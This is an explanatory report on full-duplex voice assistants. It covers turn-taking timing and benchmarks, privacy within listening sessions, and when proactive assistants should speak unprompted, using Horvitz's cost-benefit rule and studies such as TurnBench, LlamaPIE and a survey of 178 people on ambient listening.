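The first model hands slow work to a second model, which runs in the background and can reason for longer, search the web and use tools. The first model sends it the full conversation instead of a single question, keeps talking, and works the results into the conversation as they arrive.

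In Thinking Machines' own measurements, its system began replying 0.40 seconds after the user's turn ended. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 took 1.18 seconds on its minimal reasoning setting. The other systems ranged from 0.57 seconds (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on its minimal setting) to 2.14 seconds (Qwen 3.5 Omni). Even 0.40 seconds is about twice the usual gap between people. The company also says that very long sessions remain difficult and that a poor internet connection makes the experience much worse.

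OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026 and made it ChatGPT's standard voice. The model listens continuously while it speaks, and many times a second it decides whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. At launch it passed searches and harder questions to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's main model at the time, and kept the conversation going while it waited. It did not yet accept video.

Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* how OpenAI keeps that wait short. When a voice session starts, the server also opens a session with the second model and loads it with the initial context, before the user has asked anything that needs that model. The voice model can cover a brief delay by talking, but not an arbitrarily long one.

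OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, both overall and for turn-taking, interruptions and flow. OpenAI ran these tests itself and compared GPT-Live only with its own older product. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-teaching company Speak found that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Learners pause to search for words, so it is hard to tell when they have finished speaking. But this was an early evaluation by a business partner, and OpenAI published it in a product announcement.

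### Whose timing a system copies

"Human-like" timing is in practice the timing of the people in the training recordings. Moshi, for instance, was trained partly on 2,000 hours of telephone calls. People who stutter are a small minority in any general collection of speech, and the average gap between turns differs between languages. A model can therefore match the timing in its data and still seem too quick or too slow to a particular user.

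*Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) notes that turn-taking models learn to predict what two people will probably do, which is not necessarily what a robot should do. People might even prefer a machine with simpler, predictable timing.

The right timing also depends on the task. A tutor may need to interrupt a student who has made a mistake, whereas a counsellor should mostly listen. In *INSTRUCT-FD*, Tang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether six full-duplex systems could change their behaviour on request. Their 912 test cases paired synthetic conversations with instructions such as "listen silently" or "interrupt when the user contradicts something they said earlier", and another AI model judged the results.

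Google's Gemini did best, following the instructions in 64.4% of cases. It succeeded in half of the cases that called for backchannels. When instructed to interrupt, no system did so correctly more than 11.7% of the time, and Gemini never did so when the user stated a falsehood. Keeping quiet was easier, and the best system succeeded in 90.7% of cases.

*RESPOND*, by Lee, Panay and colleagues, proposes a framework, developed at Microsoft, that gives designers one dial for how often the agent murmurs acknowledgements and another for how assertively it speaks before the user has finished. A user who stutters would gain more from a control they could set themselves, or from a system that learned how long their pauses usually last.

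### What the benchmarks measure

Full-Duplex-Bench tests turn-taking by playing recorded speech to a system and analysing the sound that comes back. Its first version covers pauses, backchannels, ordinary changes of turn and interruptions by the user. Version 1.5 concentrates on overlapping speech, where the user interrupts, murmurs "mhmm" or speaks to someone else, or other people talk in the background. A good system should stop when the user interrupts and keep talking in the other three cases.

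Thinking Machines reported that its model averaged 77.8 on version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench, against 46.8 for GPT-realtime-2.0 on its minimal setting and 54.3 for the best competitor it tested, a version of Gemini. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-Live had improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench. The companies used different baselines, so these figures don't show which of the two models is better, but both results suggest a large advance over turn-based products.

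Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TURNBENCH*, use recordings of people talking to each other. The team, led from the voice company Sesame, recorded 106 voice actors in 30 hours of conversation, from casual chat to argument and instruction. Three annotators labelled every stretch of speech. A system processes the recordings and has to mark the moments when a turn ends and when somebody interrupts. The benchmark counts how many real events the system catches, how often it raises a false alarm, and how late it is. These are the results for the ends of turns:

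| System | Method | Ends of turns caught | Pauses mistaken for ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Server VAD | Silence alone | 95.5% | 52.5% | 282 ms |
| OpenAI Semantic VAD | Silence and wording | 30.3% | 1.8% | 793 ms |
| Voice activity projection | Continuous prediction | 84.5% | 5.5% | 368 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | Model's own choice | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1,234 ms |
| Moshi | Model's own choice | 23.3% | 4.4% | 702 ms |

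The first two rows show two settings of the same OpenAI product. Server VAD reacts to silence and would cut into more than half of the pauses. Semantic VAD waits longer if the words suggest an unfinished thought. It almost never cuts in, but it misses most of the real endings. Of the 14 systems tested, voice activity projection has the best balance between avoiding interruptions and detecting endings.

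Voice activity projection's lead over the commercial products is probably smaller than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues trained some research models further on recordings made for the benchmark but tested the commercial tools without further training. The delays are also measured differently. Voice activity projection's delay ends when the model detects the end of the turn, while Gemini's ends when a spoken reply begins, so it includes the time needed to compose the reply and send it over the internet.

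No accurate system responds nearly as fast as the people in the recordings. In smooth changes of turn, the next speaker started a median of 151 milliseconds before the current one had finished. These conversations contained more overlap than ordinary telephone calls, so that figure is probably faster than usual.

Voice activity projection detected 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 milliseconds, and wrongly reacted to 10.7% of backchannels and noises. Server VAD reacted in 184 milliseconds but mistook nearly half of the backchannels and noises for interruptions. An assistant that stops as soon as it detects a voice is worse at conversation, because an interruption and a backchannel can sound the same at the start. Interrupted speakers in the recordings kept talking for a median of 1.48 seconds before they gave way, longer than either system's delay.

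All the TurnBench dialogues are in English, between two people in a studio. A good score is weak evidence of how well an assistant would take turns in a kitchen with three people, or with a user who stutters. The benchmark also does not score full-duplex models on interruptions, and it has not been used to test GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' model.

### Talk that was not meant for the machine

When several people are in a room, an assistant has to determine whether a remark was meant for it, as well as whether the speaker has finished. Rudaz and colleagues examined video of people interacting with machines that could not tell whether a remark was meant for them. Some recordings, from 2022, show visitors to a French museum with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Others, from 2025, show people in Brittany using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on a phone. The two machines differed greatly in what they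 could say, but both appear to have relied on silence to decide when to speak, and both treated any speech they detected as a remark that needed an answer.

In one recording, ChatGPT is running on a phone and teaching a card game to Cédric, a beginner playing with two more experienced men. Cédric asks how many cards each player gets. His friend Guillaume holds up three fingers and mouths "trois", but ChatGPT recommends ten. Guillaume shakes his head and mouths "trois" again, while the third man questions the number under his breath. ChatGPT does not change its answer until Cédric says aloud that his friend prefers three. It then replies that three is perfect. The men hold a second conversation in gestures and whispers to keep ChatGPT from responding.

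A visually impaired woman, whom the researchers call Emma, was using a voice assistant for the first time, with ChatGPT reading her the newspaper. Whenever it paused, she said "oui" or "d'accord", as people do to show that they are following. Five times it broke off in the middle of its next sentence and started again. After the fifth, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, as if she had made a mistake. She gave no audible acknowledgements for the remaining minutes, and the interruptions stopped.

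The researchers analysed a few excerpts closely, so they cannot say how common such behaviour is. One of the researchers was also a player in the card game, and they inferred ChatGPT's reliance on silence from OpenAI's developer documentation. The recordings nevertheless show that people can make a conversation look smooth by giving up ordinary habits of talk. Benchmark scores leave out this effort, and the system may get the credit for it.

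Full-duplex models address both of these problems. OpenAI says that GPT-Live handles nearby conversations better and will stay quiet if a user asks it to. Full-Duplex-Bench 1.5 includes speech to another person as well as backchannels, so the higher scores are evidence of some progress. A comparable study of GPT-Live in people's homes would be better evidence.

### What changes for privacy within a session

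Turn-based voice modes already kept the microphone on throughout a session, because detecting a silence requires processing the sound around it. OpenAI's servers were receiving streamed audio before GPT-Live. GPT-Live changes how much of that audio reaches the main model, and when.

Unlike a turn-based model, a full-duplex model keeps taking in new input while it speaks, so a remark that a user makes to a child over the assistant's answer becomes part of that input. Background voices do too, even if the model doesn't respond to them, because it has to process a voice to disregard it. This input can influence later replies. In Thinking Machines' design, the full conversation also goes to the second model whenever the first one needs help.

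The maker can also turn the continuous stream back into a written record. Uberti and Malkani explain that ChatGPT's display, and parts of OpenAI's safety and analytics systems, still need separate messages. A server therefore works out whose turn it was and assembles a transcript, which it revises until the attribution is reliable. A final version goes to the analytics logs. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) adds that automated checks examine what the user says during the conversation and can interrupt a reply or end the call.

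Session audio can also go to systems the user does not know about. Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI sent it a growing share of real ChatGPT voice sessions, which also went to Advanced Voice Mode. Users heard only Advanced Voice Mode, while GPT-Live silently processed the same speech. A company could test a turn-based model in the same way, so this practice does not depend on full-duplex listening.

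Full-duplex listening does not have to extend beyond the session, which in ChatGPT starts when somebody taps a button. The company's policies, not the way the model takes turns, determine how long the audio is kept and who may review it. The main risk is that someone leaves a session open. OpenAI built GPT-Live to sustain long calls by compressing the earlier conversation, so a device left on a kitchen table with a session open could pick up an evening of conversation.

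Better turn-taking may make it easier for people to forget that such a session is running. The card players knew that ChatGPT could hear them because it answered whenever they spoke up. They hid only what would have triggered a reply, and did not try to keep their gestures out of view of the phone's camera. An assistant that correctly stays silent through a family conversation gives the family no such reminder that it is still picking up sound.

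## How an assistant decides whether to speak first

Turn-taking models work within a conversation that somebody has already started. A proactive assistant also has to decide whether to start one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes the choice as whether and when to intervene, given that most moments call for no intervention. A scheduled reminder avoids the problem because the user has already made the choice. The choice becomes difficult when software has to judge from a calendar, a screen or the talk in a room whether somebody would welcome help.

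### Weighing benefit against cost

The usual rule goes back to 1999, when Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, argued that software should act unasked only if the user can expect to gain more from action than from inaction. Let p be the probability that the user wants help at a given moment. Let B be the benefit of speaking if they do, and C the cost of speaking if they don't, both compared with staying silent. Speaking has an expected benefit of pB and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so the assistant should speak when

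pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(B + C).

If an unwanted remark does as much harm as a useful one does good, the assistant should speak only when it is more than 50% sure the remark will be useful. If the benefit of a useful remark (B) is 4 and the harm of an unwanted one (C) is 6, it needs to be more than 60% sure.

Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the rule in LookOut, an add-on for the company's Outlook email program. Whenever the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want their calendar. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user a question, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment. In one mode, it spoke through an animated character.

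The threshold depends on the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so C rises and the software needs stronger evidence before it speaks. A missed chance to help matters more when the user is in a hurry, so B rises and the software can act on weaker evidence.

Asking first is a compromise between acting and staying silent. Suppose that when the user wants help, acting is worth 4 and asking is worth 3, because asking adds a step. When the user doesn't want help, acting is worth −6 and asking is worth −2. With these invented values, LookOut should stay silent when the chance that the user wants help is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and 80%, and act without asking when it is above 80%. A spoken question interrupts the user more than a small box on a screen does, so asking first helps less with a voice assistant.

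Horvitz also studied when LookOut should offer help with scheduling. Data from several users showed that people wanted more time with a long message than a short one before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer when the message was longer. If the user ignored the character, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz modelled this behaviour on a courteous butler who notices when people are too busy even to answer.

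### Why an accurate detector can still be a nuisance

The rule is hard to satisfy when good moments to speak are rare. An assistant might have 200 chances to speak in a day, but the user needs help at only four of them. If its detector catches 90% of those four and raises a false alarm at 5% of the other 196, the assistant makes an average of 3.6 useful interruptions and 9.8 unwanted ones a day. With B at 4 and C at 6, the user gains 14.4 and loses 58.8.

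| False-alarm rate | Useful interruptions | Unwanted interruptions | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 | 9.8 | −44.4 |
| 1.2% | 3.6 | 2.4 | about 0 |
| 0.5% | 3.6 | 1.0 | +8.5 |
| Assistant never speaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector in the first row makes the right choice at 95% of the 200 points, but an assistant that never speaks is right at 98%. When the detector raises an alarm, the chance that the user wants help is only 27%, far below the 60% that the rule requires. Catching more of the good moments would barely help, since even a detector that caught all four would need a false-alarm rate below 1.4% to reach that threshold.

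If the four moments are instead emergencies and B is 100, the threshold falls to about 6%, and the same detector with the same 9.8 false alarms leaves the user 301 points better off. This fits the findings of *Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 21 studies, most of them about homes or cars, in which people used or reflected on a voice assistant that spoke first. The review found a clear benefit only in safety-critical and emergency situations, and mixed results for everything else.

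Interviews about everyday situations show the same conflict, which researchers have named the "proactivity dilemma". The interviewers showed 15 people storyboards in which a voice assistant spoke unprompted at home, sometimes with other people present. Many participants thought this would be useful for urgent or critical matters, but they also worried that the assistant would intrude, interfere when several people were together, or take decisions out of their hands. They were reacting to drawings, so their objections may differ from those they would have after a month with such a device.

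### What an interruption costs

C is larger for speech than for a phone notification, because a user can leave a notification until later, whereas a spoken message takes up their attention when it arrives. *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* warns that a single badly timed announcement can make someone angry, and recommends that designers err on the side of silence.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) summarizes research on notifications, which has found that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breakpoints, such as the end of a subtask, and generally more disruptive the busier the person is. An assistant could therefore hold a message until the user finishes what they are doing, but it would have to observe them to know when that is. Even a user who is free may not welcome a message. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites evidence that people's openness to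 a message also depends on its content, its source, and how they have responded to earlier ones. People also differ in how much initiative they want from a machine.

Some of the cost may come later, as lost trust. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people scenarios about AI agents that do work nobody has requested. Participants' trust fell sharply after an agent once went further than the user wanted, for instance by making a change instead of suggesting it, even though the result was correct. Later good behaviour did not necessarily restore that trust. The simple rule leaves this out because it treats each decision separately. If one overstep makes the user less willing to accept the next ten offers, C should include the value of those offers.

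Participants in the same study often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it if the agent worked while they were inactive, such as at night, even when they had to correct the result. For many tasks, the agent can therefore start work without being asked and wait to mention it. Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software in simulated working weeks, and found that the agents had particular trouble postponing work that competed with the user's own.

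### Two bodies of research and no agreed measure

Horvitz's rule is more than 25 years old, yet many recent proactive systems have no explicit cost of interruption. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants, attributes this to two bodies of research that have rarely cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers developed rigorous ways to estimate the cost of an interruption, but had no assistant that could help much when it did interrupt. Since 2024, developers have had capable software but have accounted for different parts of the cost. Some penalise false alarms, while others consider mental load, social awkwardness or computing time.

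*Proactive Agent* (2024) introduced ProactiveBench, a collection of 6,790 events for training and testing agents that offer help unasked. *PRISM* (2026) uses a decision-theoretic gate, similar to Horvitz's rule, to decide whether to offer help. The gate is separate from the part of the system that writes the response. On ProactiveBench, PRISM produced 22.78% fewer false alarms than strong alternatives.

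Both report their results as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of interventions that were right) with recall (the share of the right moments that the system caught). The best model in *Proactive Agent* scored 66.47%. A score of about 66% could come from 50% precision and 97% recall, or from 80% precision and 56% recall. With B at 4 and C at 6, an assistant needs precision above 60% to do more good than harm, so only the second combination would help on balance. F1 does not distinguish between them because it does not account for how much harm a wrong intervention does.

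An argues that the main obstacle is now the lack of an agreed measure of success. Phone health apps can avoid this problem by randomly sending or withholding a prompt at each decision point, then checking a validated short-term outcome, such as whether the person goes for a walk soon afterwards. A general assistant might mention a diary clash in the morning and a missing ingredient in the evening, and no single outcome shows whether both remarks were worth making. Without such a measure, developers have no shared reward for training a model to intervene well. An proposes a benchmark that explicitly penalises interruptions and has tried its scoring on 131.5 hours of labelled material, but the trial used machine scoring and did not involve people who experienced the interruptions.

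### Tests of unprompted speech

Thinking Machines built two tests of how well a model speaks up when the user hasn't just asked it a question. TimeSpeak tests whether the model can speak at times the user has specified, such as every four seconds to guide a breathing exercise. CueSpeak tests whether it responds to a cue while the user is still talking, for example by supplying the right word whenever the user slips into another language. Another AI model marks each response and gives credit only if the content and timing are both right.

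For vision, Thinking Machines adapted ProactiveVideoQA, in which the user asks a question and then plays a video that eventually answers it. The model should stay quiet until the answer appears. Scores run from 0 to 100, but a model that never speaks gets 25. The company also asked models to count repetitions of an exercise and to say "start" and "stop" as an action began and ended. It reports that no existing model other than its own could meaningfully perform the visual tasks or the two speech tests. The others, including OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0, stayed silent or gave wrong answers.

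In all these tests, the user has told the model beforehand what to speak about. The model has to notice the right moment and respond quickly, but it does not have to judge whether anyone wants help. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026), which tested systems on the same videos with two kinds of instruction, suggests that this judgment is harder. Its proposed system did worse with only a broad role than with a specific objective. A competing system, Dispider, made few unwanted remarks in one of the conditions, but its F1 score was 1.09% because it missed nearly every moment when it should have spoken.

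In *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take the initiative without such instructions, as people sometimes do when they interrupt to correct a mistake or shout a warning. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics, each in several versions that differed by one sentence. In some versions the speaker asked the model a question, in others the speaker stated a falsehood or was about to do something dangerous, and in a neutral version nothing called for a response. The speaker then kept talking.

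Across seven versions of five openly available model families, falsehoods and dangers changed how often a model started to speak by at most six percentage points. Silence had a far greater effect. A pause of 1.5 seconds raised the rate for one model, PersonaPlex, from 10% to 83%. Having the speaker say at the outset, "if I say anything that is wrong, please just interrupt me straight away", made little difference to PersonaPlex or Moshi, the two models tested this way.

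Peng and colleagues also paused the monologue for ten seconds after the crucial sentence to give these two models time to respond. Only 14 to 15% of their replies to a falsehood challenged it, and 4 to 7% of their replies to a danger contained a warning. Better timing alone would not fix this, because the models usually missed the problem even when they had time to speak. The result may not hold for stronger systems, since the researchers did not test GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' model.

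*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-Live, Google's Gemini Live and five other systems. One task was to correct a user's grammar while they were still speaking, and no system managed it within the required window of 50 to 300 milliseconds after the wrong word. People would probably fail too, since even choosing between prepared replies takes them longer than that. The researchers dropped a similar window from another task after every system scored zero.

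*FLUID* (2026), a paper on spoken guidance during practical tasks, criticises fixed windows of this kind. Its own windows open at the first sign that the user needs help, or when the user stops talking, and close when the help would no longer be useful. Remarks inside the window earn more or less credit depending on their timing, instead of passing or failing.

Low scores can also reflect how a company has set up its product. *EgoVoice* (2026) tested whether systems could give spoken guidance during 170 physical tasks while watching video from the user's point of view. The commercial voice services scored an F1 of at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they respond only after the user has spoken, and people working with their hands say little. A model trained for the job did much better, but still reached only 0.274. One system built from separate components also talked for too long.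 In 62% of the cases where it had given the right advice, it was still talking when the user began the relevant step.

### Knowing when to wait

A relevant remark can still come too early. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in 35 typed group conversations, in which 89 people discussed research topics or planned a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed. Each participant then marked the ideal point and acceptable range for a message, or said that it should not appear at all. The study collected 1,091 judgments from people who had been in the conversation, whereas most earlier tests relied on invented dialogues or outside raters.

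Participants agreed unanimously on the ideal point for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was a stretch that everybody found acceptable. The researchers then asked 15 AI models, in 28 configurations, to place each message.

| Who chose the moment | Matched at least one person's ideal point | Came before anyone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models that saw the whole conversation | 57.8% | not reported here |
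| Models that decided live | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders who decided live | 23.7% | 39.7% |

Random placement would have matched an ideal point 3.7% of the time. The model figures are averages, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, reached 32.8% when it decided live, ahead of the outsiders. Live decisions are hard for everyone because a better moment may follow a good one, but the models' written reasoning suggests that they seldom considered this. In about 93% of their justifications for speaking, the models argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn, and in 0.14% they considered waiting. Letting them see five turns ahead raised their average score only to 22.4%.

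Horvitz's formula has a similar gap if a designer applies it to each moment in isolation, because it compares speaking now with not speaking at all. Horvitz did advise designers to consider the value of deferring an action. If a message can wait, the assistant should compare speaking now with speaking at the best moment it expects later, allowing for the risk of missing the chance to speak.

### Whispering and overhearing

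An assistant can also make its mistakes less disruptive by saying very little. *LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that follows its wearer's conversations and whispers one to three words through a headset, such as a name the wearer has forgotten. A small language model runs continuously and decides at each silence whether the wearer needs help. If so, it calls a larger model to write the words, though the larger model can still stay silent. Both models' input includes what the assistant has already said, because without it they tended to repeat themselves.

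Fifteen people read a passage and then answered questions about it in an interview. Their accuracy was 37% without help and 87% with LlamaPIE. They also found it much less disruptive than asking ChatGPT by voice or text, so unrequested help can interrupt a conversation less than help a person has to stop and ask for. But the interview was a favourable test, because a person who hesitates over a question about a text they have just read almost certainly wants the answer, which is not true of most pauses in a dinner conversation.

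The small model's usefulness depends heavily on the setting and the scoring. On one set of synthetic dialogues, where roughly one decision in eight called for help, it had a reported precision of 76% and recall of 72%, which imply a false-alarm rate of about 3.4%. On the imaginary day with four good moments in 200, the same rates would produce 2.9 useful whispers and 6.6 unwanted ones, a net loss if each unwanted one carries a penalty of 6. If a whisper is so easy to ignore that the penalty is only 1, the wearer comes out ahead. The wearer also comes out ahead with a penalty of 6 if whispers one turn early or late are counted as correct, because the implied false-alarm rate then drops to about 0.9%.

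Zhu and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Overhearing LLM Agents*, count LlamaPIE among "overhearing agents", which follow a conversation between people and help from the background instead of joining in. Some are always active. Others start when the user presses a button, when a rule applies (for example, when a meeting begins), or after the conversation ends. An always-active agent can wear people out with suggestions. In an earlier study by the same researchers and a colleague, agents that waited for the user to call them activated one-fifth as often as always-active agents.

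That is a large reduction in possible interruptions, but it doesn't show how many of the missing activations would have been useful. Zhu and Callison-Burch suggest that some would have been, because people cannot always tell when they need help. A button also requires users to notice that they need help, which proactive assistants are supposed to do for them.

### How to open a conversation

Once an assistant has decided to speak, it still has to get the user's attention. People do this with what social scientists call "access rituals", such as a greeting, a wave, a look, or the question "do you have a moment?" ADAPT Centre's *Be Proactive! The Future of Voice Assistants?* describes research into which of these might suit a voice assistant speaking to somebody who is busy. The question about having a moment resembles LookOut's option of asking first. It takes little effort to answer and lets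 the person refuse before hearing the whole message.

Copying these habits did not work in the most direct test. In *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* (2024), Edwards, Doyle and colleagues showed 80 people videos in which a synthetic voice interrupted an unseen Tetris player with an unrelated question. The adaptive version imitated what people had done in earlier experiments. It waited for a lull in the game and reworded the questions, so that "Do you have any cats or dogs?" became "Got any pets?" It came in sooner and spoke 10% faster if the situation was marked urgent, and in easy games it opened with "hey" or "excuse me". The static version always read the question as written, at the same speed, after about four seconds, and was timed to avoid lulls.

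The researchers expected viewers to prefer the adaptive version, but all three of their hypotheses failed. Viewers did not think its interruptions were better timed. They rated it as a poorer conversational partner than the static voice, with a less appropriate way of interrupting. In their comments, they also described it as less consistent and less socially appropriate.

The experiment changed timing, speed, wording and openers together, so it cannot show whether the fault lay with "excuse me" or with the curt "Got any pets?" The viewers were also watching someone else being interrupted, and may have cared less than a player would about an interruption timed for a lull. Still, the result counts against the assumption that a habit people find polite in each other will seem polite in a machine. Meck, Draxler and Vogt (2023) note in *How May I Interrupt?* that research on in-car assistants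 has concentrated on when to interrupt and paid less attention to how to phrase the interruption.

An assistant may be safer starting with a wordless signal. The prototype in *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* moved and lit up in a coloured pattern before it spoke, to give people time to turn their attention to it. *Jarvis* (2026), an agent for group discussions, can "raise a hand" when it has spotted an error and wait for somebody to let it speak. Participants rated it 3.57 for unintrusiveness when it spoke outright and 4.70 when it raised a hand, but the hand-raising session always came second, so they may have grown used to the agent. They rated the appropriateness of its timing similarly in both sessions.

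## What an assistant must observe in order to speak first

An assistant that points out errors in a group discussion has to follow the whole discussion. Horvitz's rule weighs the benefit of a remark against the annoyance it causes, but leaves out the privacy people lose when software follows everything they say. They lose that privacy whether or not the assistant ever speaks. An assistant that reads email creates much the same problem without a microphone.

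### From a remark to a suggestion

Suppose Mira tells Tom over dinner, "The clinic has moved my scan to Thursday at nine, so I can't take the car in." A proactive assistant could offer to move the garage booking. To do so, it would have to sense the remark, transcribe it, infer what Mira needs, remember it and speak up, and each step exposes different information.

The microphone picks up Mira's sentence along with the rest of dinner, the television and any guests. Software could use the sound to work out when people are at home, even without recognising a word. Coggins (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the Age of Social Robots*, imagines a companion robot with a microphone and cameras for eyes. It might overhear a couple discussing their finances, or film someone who is undressing and believes they are alone.

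Transcription turns the sound into text, which takes up little space and is easy to search. Somebody could find the word "scan" in a year of transcripts in seconds, which would be hard to do with the audio.

Inference adds information that nobody stated. The assistant has to work out that Thursday's garage booking is now a problem and that Mira might want help with it. It could just as easily infer that she is ill. Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users’ Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, warn that continuous audio would support inferences about family dynamics, relationships and habits. They cite a study of ten people's day-long recordings, whose participants worried about exposing confidential information and about software forming a false picture of them. They also report that Amazon and Google have patented ways to pick keywords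 out of nearby speech and use them to target advertisements. The patents do not show that either company has done this, but software that can infer Mira's needs could also help advertisers target her.

The assistant then has to keep a record of the scan to remind her on Wednesday. As long as that record exists, a hacker might steal it or the police might ask for it. Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues point out in *Use Case* that police had already requested smart-speaker recordings for investigations by 2018. Tabassum and colleagues cite a separate survey of 116 smart-speaker owners in which people disliked the idea of companies keeping their recordings permanently, especially recordings of children and guests.

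Finally, an assistant can disclose private information by speaking. "You have your scan on Thursday, so shall I move the garage booking?" is helpful if Mira and Tom are alone, but if Mira's mother is at the table, she learns about the scan. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the assistant says it aloud. "You have a clash on Thursday" would reveal less, and so would a message on Mira's phone. But to use these options only when they are needed, the assistant would have to know who is present, which means observing more.

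A maker can run the earlier steps on the device so the sound never reaches the maker's servers. The device would still have to process audio from the whole dinner and could still tell Mira's mother about the scan.

An assistant needs much less data for some kinds of initiative than for others:

| Kind of initiative | Example | What the assistant has to process, even on a day when it says nothing |
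|---|---|---|
| Scheduled by the user | Reminding somebody to take tablets at eight | One stored sentence and a clock |
| Triggered by data it already holds | Pointing out that two appointments clash | The whole calendar, including entries about other people |
| Inferred from continuous observation | Offering to move the garage booking after Mira's remark | All speech within range of the microphone |

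A scheduled reminder reveals almost nothing until the assistant speaks. But if the assistant reminds someone to take their tablets at eight while guests are in the kitchen, the guests will hear it.

### Five hours of talk

If a household talks for five hours a day within range of a smart speaker and makes 20 six-second requests, a wake word limits the speech exposed by those requests to two minutes a day. Accidental activations of four seconds each might add about eight seconds at 0.40 an hour, the highest overall rate that Dubois and colleagues measured, or 19 seconds at the 0.95 an hour they found for one speaker during one series. An assistant that listens for chances to help has to process all 300 minutes, 150 times as much as the requests alone. Over a year, that is 1,825 hours instead of about 12.

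The design determines how much of this speech reaches the maker. The device could analyse everything itself and send the maker a 30-second excerpt only when the detector finds a possible reason to speak. Suppose the detector finds one 13.4 times a day, as the imaginary detector with a 5% false-alarm rate did.

| Design | Speech processed for meaning each day | Speech sent to the maker each day |
|---|---|---|
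| Wake word, requests processed in the cloud | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Ambient listening in the cloud | 300 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Ambient listening on the device, with excerpts and requests sent to the cloud | 300 minutes | About 9 minutes |

Local processing therefore removes most of the exposure to the company, but the nine minutes still include excerpts that nobody in the household chose to send, mostly from false alarms.

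Minutes are a crude measure because some speech is far more sensitive than the rest. But people choose what to put in a request, while the other 298 minutes contain what they said to each other, including arguments and gossip about people who are not there.

Horvitz's rule can be extended to include this cost. Let E be the harm that a household attaches to a day of exposure, on the same scale as B, the benefit of a useful remark, and C, the cost of an unwanted one. The assistant's net value for the day is then

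(B × useful remarks) − (C × unwanted remarks) − E.

With B at 4 and C at 6, the imaginary detector with a 0.5% false-alarm rate left its user 8.5 points better off each day. If the household counts each hour of exposed talk as a loss of 1.7 points, less than half the value of one useful remark, five hours cancel the whole gain. An assistant that listens all day and never speaks then scores −8.5 instead of zero.

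Adding E does not change the threshold for speaking. The assistant has already processed the dinner conversation when it decides whether to speak, and staying silent cannot undo that exposure, so it should still speak whenever p > C/(B + C). E matters earlier, when someone decides whether to turn on ambient listening, in which rooms and for how long. Because a benchmark that penalises only interruptions leaves out E, it can show which of two listening assistants is better but not whether either is worth having.

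Leaving E out also encourages developers to collect more data. If a camera reduced the false-alarm rate from 1.2% to 0.5%, the original rule would value it at about 8.5 points a day to the user, with no penalty, even though the household might object to living with it.

### What 178 people would share

Nobody has a reliable figure for E, but Tabassum and colleagues asked people when they would accept the exposure. In January 2019 they surveyed 178 American adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Always-listening assistants were not yet on sale, so they described an imaginary one that used conversations at home to offer help without waiting for a command.

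Each participant listened to about two minutes of a real conversation and imagined being one of the speakers. The 33 excerpts came from collections that linguists use and covered subjects such as health, relationships, shopping and travel. Participants suggested at least three services the assistant could offer after hearing the excerpt. They rated how useful each service would be and how comfortable they would feel about it. They then said whether they would let the assistant use the full conversation, part of it or none of it in return. They also rated how sensitive the conversation was.

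Most of the 517 services in the analysis were similar to what voice assistants already did on command. Others depended on listening, such as recognising plans in a conversation and offering to add them to a calendar. Participants generally considered the services useful, but many disliked the constant listening, especially those who did not use a smart speaker. They were more willing to share a conversation if they:

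- did not find it sensitive;
- felt comfortable with the service and saw a benefit in it;
- already owned a stand-alone voice assistant.

Their other worries included irrelevant suggestions, interruptions, security and a loss of control.

The list of services weakens the case for ambient listening. If people mostly want things they can already get by asking, the extra 298 minutes of exposure mainly save them the trouble of asking. But people in 2019 may not have been able to imagine what a much more capable assistant would notice.

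The participants were also judging somebody else's conversation, which protected their privacy and let the researchers include subjects that people might have withheld. But it is probably easier to share a stranger's medical problem than one's own. Each participant also knew what the conversation contained before deciding whether to share it, whereas a household that switches on ambient listening has to decide before anyone has spoken. To leave out the sensitive parts, the assistant must first process them at least enough to recognise that they are sensitive.

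### Why the setting matters

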